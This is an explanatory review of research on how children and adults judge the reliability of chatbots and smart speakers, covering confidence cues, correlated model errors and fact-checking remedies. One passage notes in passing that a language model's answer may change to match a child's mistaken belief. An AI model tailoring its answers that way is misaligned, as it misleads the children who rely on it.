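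Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the answer, or a button they had to click before going on. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who saw just the icon. Nearly half of the people given the optional button clicked it, and those who were already doubtful may have been more likely to do so. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true answers from false ones or more willing to believe any answer.

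In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A text chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For about half of the participants, it used a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot.

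The odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems more likely to have made people agree more in general than to have made them worse at spotting errors.

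Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right. But there was no clear difference in how often they checked right and wrong answers. Eighty-two people visited other websites (not counting AI tools) for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and warmth made no clear difference to checking.

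Both experiments tested adults using text. A young child talking to a smart speaker may have no search button, or may be unable to read the results. Friendliness also affects preschoolers' trust in people, so it probably affects their trust in a machine too, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

### What a confident answer is worth

The likelihood ratio from the research on people can also be used to compare a confident machine with a confident person. Suppose a machine rarely hedges, and does so only slightly more often when it is wrong. In this invented example, it is right 80% of the time and sounds confident on 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. A confident answer therefore raises the odds that it is right from 4 to 1 to about 4.13 to 1, and the probability from 80% to only about 80.5%.

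| How the speaker sounds, over 1,000 answers | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 784 | 190 | 80.5% |
| Hesitant | 16 | 10 | 61.5% |

A girl who believes the speaker only when it sounds confident will accept 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, so her discrimination score is 3 points. If she used the same rule with the grandfather in the earlier example, who is equally accurate, her score would be 60 points.

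If the girl trusts the speaker's confidence as much as her grandfather's, she will be about 92% sure of each confident answer. She will expect about 75 of the 974 confident answers to be wrong, but 190 are.

Children who interpret a machine's confidence as they would a person's are therefore likely to trust many spoken answers too much. Adults appear to make this mistake with text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers. Children may be more vulnerable, since five- and six-year-olds continue to believe a confident witness after learning that she was wrong. But few studies have tested this directly with children and language models. Children might notice that a machine sounds equally sure of everything, or they might never have taken its tone as a sign of knowledge.

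Whether the girl is overconfident also depends on which model the speaker uses. About 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to the difficult factual questions were correct, so being 92% sure of them would be about right. The same confidence would be far too high for Claude Fable 5.1, whose answers were correct about 76% of the time, even though both models could speak to her in the same voice.

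## Where does the comparison with a human informant fail?

Children seem to judge machines by much the same rules they use to judge people, but those rules work because of facts about people that don't always hold for language models. A person's record belongs to one lasting individual. Someone who gets easy things wrong usually gets hard things wrong too, and two people who give the same answer have often learned it independently. People also have intentions, and others can hold them responsible for what they say.

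### A new model behind the same voice

In Corriveau and Harris's experiments, preschoolers who had heard a woman misname four objects still avoided her a week later. This was sensible, because she was the same woman and had probably not learned many new words since. People's reliability usually changes slowly. When a school replaces a teacher, the children can see that the new teacher is a different person.

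A company can replace the model in a smart speaker overnight and keep the same name, voice and casing. Suppose a girl has checked 300 of her speaker's answers and found 279 (93%) right. The company then switches to a model that is right 76% of the time. (These are roughly the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon's and Claude Fable 5.1's answers to difficult questions.) If the girl keeps one running count, starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, she will still expect 89% accuracy after another 100 answers, even if she notices every error. If the voice had changed too, she might have started a new count, and her estimate after those 100 answers would have been 75%.

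A device's past performance can also make a child too skeptical. A child who gave up on a scripted smart speaker because it kept saying "I don't know" may still ignore it after a much better language model replaces the script.

Children give recent answers more weight, which should help them adjust when a language model becomes less accurate. But they showed this habit in a word game by Flanagan and colleagues in which a buzzer marked every error. A language model's errors come with no such signal, and a fall in accuracy from 93% to 76% adds only about one wrong answer in every six.

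### Easy questions and hard ones

The naming experiments depend on an inference from easy questions to hard ones, which works because people generally learn common words before rare ones.

Language models also tend to do better on common facts, but even one that answers many difficult questions correctly, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, sometimes gets an easy one wrong.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a child is 90% sure that a new source is a good one. A good human informant gets an easy question wrong 1% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. For machines, the figures are 2% and 6%, because even poor models know most easy facts. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

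| How sure the child should be that the source is good | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 90% | 90% |
| After one right answer to an easy question | 95% | 90% |
| After one wrong answer to an easy question | 15% | 75% |

A single blunder is much stronger evidence that a person is unreliable than that a language model is. Another difference matters more for children. They can mostly check only the answers to easy questions, and a model's correct answers to those reveal very little about how it will do on hard ones. For example, a girl whose smart speaker correctly tells her the color of bananas still doesn't know whether to believe what it says about octopuses.

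If a model gives wrong answers because it lacks some piece of knowledge, all the questions that need that knowledge should go right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups of questions and found none within a single model when each answer came from an independent run. A wrong answer to one question did not make a wrong answer to another noticeably more likely.

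Across 24 models, a model that failed many questions was more likely to fail others. Apart from this effect of overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions, and it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. These results suggest that a mistake is some evidence of how good a model is overall, but little evidence of which of its other answers are wrong. They are only indirect evidence on the inference children make, because Ali did not compare easy questions with hard ones. The method would also miss a topic that is equally difficult for every model, because it detects errors that vary together.

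### When two devices agree

Suppose the girl doubts the kitchen speaker's answer about octopuses and asks the tablet in her bedroom, which also answers that an octopus has two hearts. If two teachers had told her this separately, she would have good reason to believe it. The value of the tablet's answer depends on whether the tablet could have been wrong independently of the speaker.

The table assumes that each device is right 80% of the time and that only two answers are plausible.

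| Relationship between the two devices | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 94% |
| The tablet is wrong on 60% of the questions the speaker gets wrong | 86% |
| Both always give the same answer | 80% |

If a smart speaker and a tablet always give the same answer because they use the same model, the second answer adds no evidence. Two classmates who repeat what their teacher said also share a source, but a child who was in the class knows that. A child can't tell from looking at the two devices that they use the same model.

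Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a direct link between the two.

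*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can weaken a second opinion. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

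*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is further evidence, but weaker than the figures suggest, because some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently.

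Children may not realize that two devices can share information. Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Theory of AI Mind* with 57 adults and 131 children aged three to eight. Participants watched videos of a man talking to two women or two smart speakers in different rooms. The two women were both named Paisia, as were the two speakers. The speakers looked different but had the same voice, as commercial speakers in one home do.

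Scotty told the first Paisia that his favorite song was "The Wheels on the Bus", and she or it played the song. He went to the other room and told the second Paisia that his favorite was actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". (For some participants, the songs were the other way around.) He then returned to the first Paisia and asked for his favorite song, and the video stopped. Participants had to say which song would play.

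Adults mostly expected the first woman to play the first song, since she had not heard about the change. But they mostly expected the first speaker to play the second song, as if telling one device had informed the other. Children showed no clear difference between women and speakers. By age five, they expected each speaker, like each woman, to go by what Scotty had told it. Children with several speakers at home may have begun to answer differently at around seven or eight, but the statistical test did not support this.

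The children's answer was not unreasonable, because Scotty had given each speaker a personal preference, and some devices really do store such things separately. Dietz and colleagues also asked about only one piece of information and did not measure trust. But if children think the same way about facts, they will count the speaker and the tablet as two separate sources for the claim that an octopus has two hearts. They may also keep trusting the tablet after noticing an error from the speaker, even though both use the same model.

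### Minds and intentions

When a person tells a child something, the child can consider whether that person knows the answer and is being honest. The person also has a reason to be careful. If an aunt makes up facts about octopuses, her niece may be annoyed with her the next day. A smart speaker faces no such consequence. The company that sells it may care about its reputation, but a six-year-old is unlikely to think of the company as the one answering.

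Many children nonetheless think that talking machines have something like a mind. The University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities* describes a survey in which around two-thirds of school pupils thought that smart speakers might have feelings or could make decisions for themselves.

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about an Alexa speaker, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a Nao robot. The children's answers to questions about mental abilities, such as thinking and knowing good from bad, averaged 1.06 for Alexa, 1.19 for Nao and 0.66 for the Roomba on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant "a little bit". These averages fell with age by about 0.16 points a year.

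When Alexa was only doing what someone had programmed it to do, 58% of the children said it could choose to do something else. When it said something that made a person cry, 24% thought it had done so on purpose, but 79% said it could have chosen not to. Children aged 10 and 11 did not reliably say this. Younger children therefore seem to hold a machine partly responsible for its words, as they might a clumsy person who hurts someone by accident.

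The evidence is mixed on whether these beliefs affect whose answers children accept. Brink and Wellman's robot study and *Living in a digital ecology* both linked such beliefs to trust. In the 2024 word game, however, Flanagan and colleagues found that children aged four to seven trusted the robot more if they believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions, but not if they believed it could think or knew good from bad.

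All of these findings are correlations, so they can't show that the beliefs caused the trust. *The Minds That Matter* comes closer to showing this, because it told six- to nine-year-olds what each of four robots could do. The robots looked the same except for their color. One could understand things, remember them and make choices; another could feel happy, sad or loved; a third could feel hungry, tired or in pain; and the fourth could do none of these things.

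In a study of 96 children, participants most wanted to learn from the robot that could think. Their interest in learning from it averaged 2.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.62 for the robot with emotions, 1.51 for the robot with bodily feelings such as hunger, and 0.99 for the robot with none of these abilities. Children rated the robot with emotions as the nicest, but they did not want to learn from it significantly more than from the robot with bodily feelings.

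Another group of children chose between names that the robots gave to unfamiliar objects. From about age seven and a half, they preferred the thinking robot's names to the emotional robot's. They showed no preference between the emotional robot's names and the bodily robot's.

A description of what a robot can do evidently affects whom older children believe. But the thinking robot was also described as able to "figure out how to do things", which comes close to saying that it was good at finding answers. Children may have trusted it because it seemed competent, whether or not they thought it had a mind. This would fit the word game, where it mattered whether children believed the robot knew a lot, but not whether they believed it could think. If so, a child who stops believing that Alexa has feelings may still believe what it says about planets.

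### What general rules can do

Children can judge a machine sensibly without mistaking it for a person. A rule such as "believe sources that have been right before" works for people, machines and books, and children seem to apply it to machines readily. In the word game, before children had any evidence about their partner, 61% chose the name the woman gave an object and 62% chose the name the robot gave, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Li and Yow also found that children trusted accurate robots and accurate humans to a similar degree.

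General rules can also work for a model that is better at some subjects than others, if children keep a separate record for each subject. Suppose a speaker correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about planets and 60 of 100 about beetles. A girl who keeps a single record will think it is right about 78% of the time, which is too low for planets and too high for beetles. If she keeps two records, she can believe the speaker about planets and look up beetles in a book.

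She would then accept 95 of the 155 right answers and only 5 of the 45 wrong ones. Without hearing any sign of doubt in the speaker's voice, she would have a discrimination score of 50 points, not far below the 60 points that the invented grandfather's hesitation produced.

Children already take some account of the topic when they ask a machine about the moon and a parent about their own first word. They can work out that the machine was not there when they learned to talk. They would find it much harder to guess that a language model answers questions about planets more accurately than questions about beetles, since both are ordinary school subjects. A child would need to learn which answers about beetles were wrong, and what she learned about the model's accuracy on each topic might not hold for a new model.

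### A person, an instrument or a reference book

Perhaps children should think of a language model as an instrument, such as a thermometer, or as a reference book, to avoid several of the mistakes that come from thinking of it as a person. People don't treat two copies of the same encyclopedia as independent sources, and they can identify a new edition by the date on its cover. A careful user also tests a thermometer at the temperatures it will have to measure. Similarly, testing a model on the kinds of questions children will ask it is a better way to judge it than asking it the color of bananas.

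Children sometimes treat AI as a tool. *Empathy or Utility* describes a study in which 80 children aged four to eight made up stories with a human or an AI partner. They thought they should treat both well, but they were concerned about the human's needs and feelings and more concerned about keeping the AI useful. Some children Flanagan and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly. One 10-year-old said that yelling at a machine was wrong because it might break the microphone sensors, though another said the robot would feel sad.

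Neither comparison explains all of the findings.

| Finding | Comparison that explains it better |
|---|---|
| Li and Yow's younger children lost more trust in an inaccurate robot than in an inaccurate woman | Instrument: one that gives obviously wrong readings is probably broken |
| Middle schoolers told Ozturk and colleagues that a chatbot was trustworthy if it did what it was built to do | Instrument: a good tool does its job |
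| In Dietz and colleagues' study, children expected each speaker to go by what it had heard | Person: each one has a separate mind |
| In Flanagan and colleagues' word game, gloating reduced trust, and older children trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman | Person: regret and bad intentions matter |
| Older children ask machines about facts and people about private life | Either: people and books both have subjects they cover |

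The first row may have another explanation, since children with less experience of machines would also lose trust in them faster. The finding from Ozturk and colleagues comes from children who had built the chatbots and so knew what they were for. Older students in the same study linked trust to openness and well-judged confidence, which people also look for in an expert.

A child can hold both views. They may call a speaker a machine and want to protect its battery, then scold it for lying, as one of the ToyTalk children did when a toy got the caterpillar story wrong. How children describe a machine may therefore not reliably predict how they respond when it talks.

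The instrument comparison also has a serious weakness for language models, because their answers can vary. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high will usually do so again tomorrow, so its owner can subtract two. An encyclopedia has the same text for every reader, even one who disagrees with it. A language model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and its answer may change to match a child's mistaken belief.

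## Can children be given the missing reliability cues?

Children as young as four check a new claim more carefully after they have noticed mistakes, and a two-hour workshop seems to have made teenagers better at judging a language model's answers. There is less evidence for other remedies, and some may only make learners trust the machine less. Nobody seems to have shown yet that any remedy helps young children tell a model's right spoken answers from its wrong ones.

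Lower trust can also lead people to reject right answers. When Yazan and colleagues tested adults with a chatbot that gave three right answers and three wrong ones, people who trusted chatbots more did better on the questions it got right and worse on the ones it got wrong. Making them more suspicious would probably have replaced one kind of mistake with the other. A remedy helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

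### Noticing mistakes leads to checking

*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) tested 60 children aged four to six in parks around San Francisco Bay. Each child listened to 12 statements about animals in an e-book and said whether each was right or wrong. Half of the children heard only true statements. For the other half, four of the 12 were plainly false, such as the claim that zebras have red and green stripes. A picture of the real animal appeared beside each statement, so children could spot the errors even if they knew nothing about the animal.

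The next chapter was about aliens called zorpies. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses, and a recorded voice said that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses. Children could tap a zorpie to take its glasses off. After each check, they could accept the claim, reject it or check another.

Children who had heard false statements about animals checked 6.63 zorpies on average, while the others checked 2.17. The typical difference between the groups was only about one zorpie, but the averages were further apart because some children in the first group checked nearly all 20. The effect remained when the researchers capped each child's count at eight.

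The extra checking makes sense given the running count of right and wrong answers. Starting from a uniform Beta(1,1) prior, a child who has heard 12 true statements should expect a 1/14 (7%) chance that the next one is false. After eight true statements and four false ones, the chance is 5/14 (36%), so a check is about five times as likely to expose a false claim.

In a second experiment, 62 children aged four to seven heard the animal facts as separate search results, each in a different voice. The share of false statements ranged from 0% to 80%, and children checked more zorpies when more of the statements had been false. Each level had only 12 or 13 children, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain. But the children evidently judged the results as a whole, since no single speaker gave them all.

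The alien claim was true in both experiments, and 115 of the 122 children eventually accepted it. Their doubt led them to check further but rarely to reject the claim. Such doubt is more useful than general distrust because the result of a check depends on whether the claim is true.

No child heard a false claim about zorpies, so Orticio and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often the children would have detected one. Simple counting gives similar results, shown in the table as the chance that a child finds at least one zorpie without three eyes.

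| Zorpies the child checks | If 2 of the 20 are exceptions | If 4 of the 20 are exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 7 | 59% | 85% |

Finding an exception would help only if the child then rejected the claim, which seems likely but which the experiment did not test.

### Errors that are rare or hard to see

Children hear far fewer obvious errors from a language model than they did from the unreliable e-book. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of a girl's questions and she notices a quarter of its errors. She will notice about one error in every 80 answers, so she will need about 320 answers to notice four, the number of obvious errors that children heard in 12 statements from the e-book. After her first 12 answers, there is an 86% chance that she has noticed no errors. If so, the model will seem to her to have been right every time, and children who had that experience with the e-book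 checked the least.

Orticio and colleagues acknowledge that errors children cannot detect will probably not make them more skeptical. Their experiments also made checking unusually easy, since children could tap once to see whether a zorpie had three eyes. A child who doubts that an octopus has two hearts cannot check that so easily.

Children can miss even absurd errors when nobody has asked them to look for any. Dangol and colleagues recount a newspaper report about eighth graders who were researching prophets. The students read in an online answer that "the Christian prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts" and wrote it down.

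Adults could show children more errors on purpose. Orticio and colleagues suggest that exposure to some obvious nonsense may prepare children for subtler misinformation, though they note that attempts to replicate a similar finding in adults have failed. The ToyTalk teachers did something similar with the toys' altered replies. In a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", they encouraged children to check the storybook, repeat their questions, notice how confident the AI sounded and ask it to explain.

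Xiao and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the lesson made children better at finding errors. Some of the lesson's advice is also more useful than the rest. Children can look in the storybook to check what the caterpillar ate, and repeating a question may reveal an inconsistent answer. The AI's tone and explanations are much less reliable signs of whether an answer is correct.

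Planted errors could also mislead children about how often a model is wrong. A child who has heard a toy get a third of its answers wrong might reject many true answers from a model that is right 95% of the time.

### Hedges on every answer

Another remedy is to have the machine express uncertainty. Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a science and mathematics chatbot that expressed uncertainty about every answer (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*). The effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers concluded that the expressions of uncertainty needed to be more credible.

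The hedging experiment is weak evidence about children because the learners were probably adults. *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025), a dissertation from the previous year, describes a program of research on adult learners. The experiment's abstract reports that learners adopted fewer wrong answers but doesn't give the size of the reduction.

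If a speaker hedges every answer, the hedges cannot help a listener decide which answers to reject. Suppose a speaker answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a boy accepts 90% of its confident answers and 40% of its hedged ones. In the last row, the speaker hedges on 10% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, like the grandfather in the earlier example.

| How the speaker hedges | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination score |
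|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| On every answer | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly when it is wrong | 68 | 11 | 30 points |

If the model hedges on every answer, the boy avoids 10 false beliefs but also misses 40 true ones. This would look like a success in a study that counted only the wrong answers he accepted. He might also stop paying attention to a phrase he hears every time, and then his results would match the first row again.

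Hedges that match a model's real chance of being right could do much better, as they did for the adults in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. They might also help children, but a child too young to value justified doubt might decide that an honest speaker is ignorant and ask a more confident one instead. An experiment with children would need to compare accurate hedges with the same hedge on every answer, and count both the right answers children reject and the wrong ones they accept.

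Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors in logic, although they did not consult other resources more often. This looks more like a real gain in discrimination, at least for one kind of error. Shorter answers might help even more in speech, because a child cannot reread a long spoken explanation to find the weak step.

People may be persuaded by a source even when they know it is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated how often an assistant had been wrong, giving an unhelpful one 5.6 out of 7 and a helpful one 3.0 on a scale that started at 1. They had noticed the difference, but the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them on 61% of final trials. People were easier to persuade when they had less confidence in their own answer. This may apply to children,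 who usually ask questions because they do not know the answer.

### Teaching children how the machine works

Learning how a talking machine works can change children's trust in it, but not always in the same direction. For *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022) held two-day online workshops in which children and parents programmed voice agents that could run on Alexa. The opening survey included 27 children, about 14 years old on average, and 19 parents.

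In about a quarter of their written answers, participants said that the programming had changed how much they trusted such agents. They most often cited where the agents get their information. Participants from the United States, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand rated Alexa less competent after programming it, but participants who had never studied AI before rated it more dependable.

Both changes could be improvements if the first group had trusted Alexa too much and the second too little. Van Brummelen and colleagues could not tell whether this was the case, because they asked participants about their trust but did not test whether participants could recognize a wrong answer. The study also had no comparison group.

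Information about sources is probably more useful with a scripted assistant than with a language model. If a scripted assistant reads from a web page, a child can ask which page and decide whether to believe it. When a language model answers from its training, the answer often doesn't come from any particular page.

Stefania Druga and Amy Ko had children train their own machine learning models and use them in programs. According to Ozturk and colleagues, this made the children more skeptical of what devices can do. The children also came to attribute a device's behavior more to its programmers than to the machine itself. Van Brummelen and colleagues cite two studies in which children trusted robots less after lessons on how people program them or how they affect society.

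All three findings concern general skepticism. Understanding that people program a smart speaker may help a child see why it wouldn't have information about her first word, but that understanding won't help her judge whether an octopus has two hearts or three.

### A workshop with a comparison group

Better evidence comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which compared 76 students at a French middle school who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The students were typically 13 to 15 years old. Those in the workshop learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practiced predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer and improving the question.

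Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems like those Abdelghani and colleagues had used before. The workshop had not covered these problems. Each problem again came with a suggested question for the chatbot. The students did not know that three of the suggestions were precise and three were vague.

| What students did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a precise suggestion | 74.4% | 79.2% |
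| Accepted a vague suggestion | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague suggestion | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Workshop students' acceptance rates for precise and vague suggestions differed by 22.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for the other students. This is consistent with workshop students being better at telling the two kinds apart, but the difference between the two gaps was small enough to be due to chance.

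The students' judgments of the chatbot's answers provide stronger evidence. Whether a suggestion was precise or vague affected these judgments more in the workshop group, and the difference was statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as a sign that workshop students judged the answers more accurately. These students also asked more follow-up questions and got slightly better final scores, so they seem to have done more than become suspicious of the chatbot.

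The workshop's effect is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole classes by school timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and the analysis left out 19 students who did not finish all six problems. If the missing students were less capable or less motivated, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

The test also covered only part of what a child needs. As in Abdelghani and colleagues' experiment, a poor answer was not necessarily false. The workshop did not teach students to check facts against outside sources. The students were teenagers typing to a chatbot, and nobody tested them again after a few weeks.

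Students' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. This is a reason to be wary of studies that ask children about their trust before and after a lesson, since children may report a change in trust without acting differently.

### Checking answers with an adult

Advice to parents often includes checking AI answers with their children. The Brookings tip sheet *Helping kids question what AI tells them* suggests an activity for children aged 10 to 14. Parent and child ask an AI a factual question, such as whether it snowed in Boston last week, and then find at least one credible source that confirms the answer. It also recommends checking at least three other reliable sources before a child relies on an AI's answer. Scientific American advises parents to comment aloud on suspicious AI summaries and describe how they compare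 a claim with other sources.

This advice is sensible, but the tip sheet offers no evidence that children who follow it become better at spotting wrong answers on their own. Flanagan and colleagues' word game provides some indirect support. Children in that game quickly adjusted their trust because they learned after each round whether their partner had been right. A parent who looks up answers can give a child the same feedback about a smart speaker, including errors the child would have missed.

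Adults often miss errors too, so parents need to look answers up. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants, who were college students and other adults, had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

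Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know little that an answer could conflict with. A parent has the same problem if they know no more about octopuses than the child does.

A parent could tell younger children that the speaker makes mistakes. Preschoolers act on such warnings, but they cannot tell from a general warning which answers to reject. Looking up a particular answer gives the child a reason to keep or reject it.

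What a child learns about the speaker also depends on which answers the family checks. If they check only the ones that sound suspicious, the child will see more errors than the speaker usually makes and may trust it too little. If they check only easy facts, the child may trust it too much. Picking answers at random avoids both problems, but the family may have to check many before finding an error. If the speaker is right 95% of the time, a family that checks 10 answers has a 60% chance of finding no errors, and one that checks 50 still has about an 8% chance.
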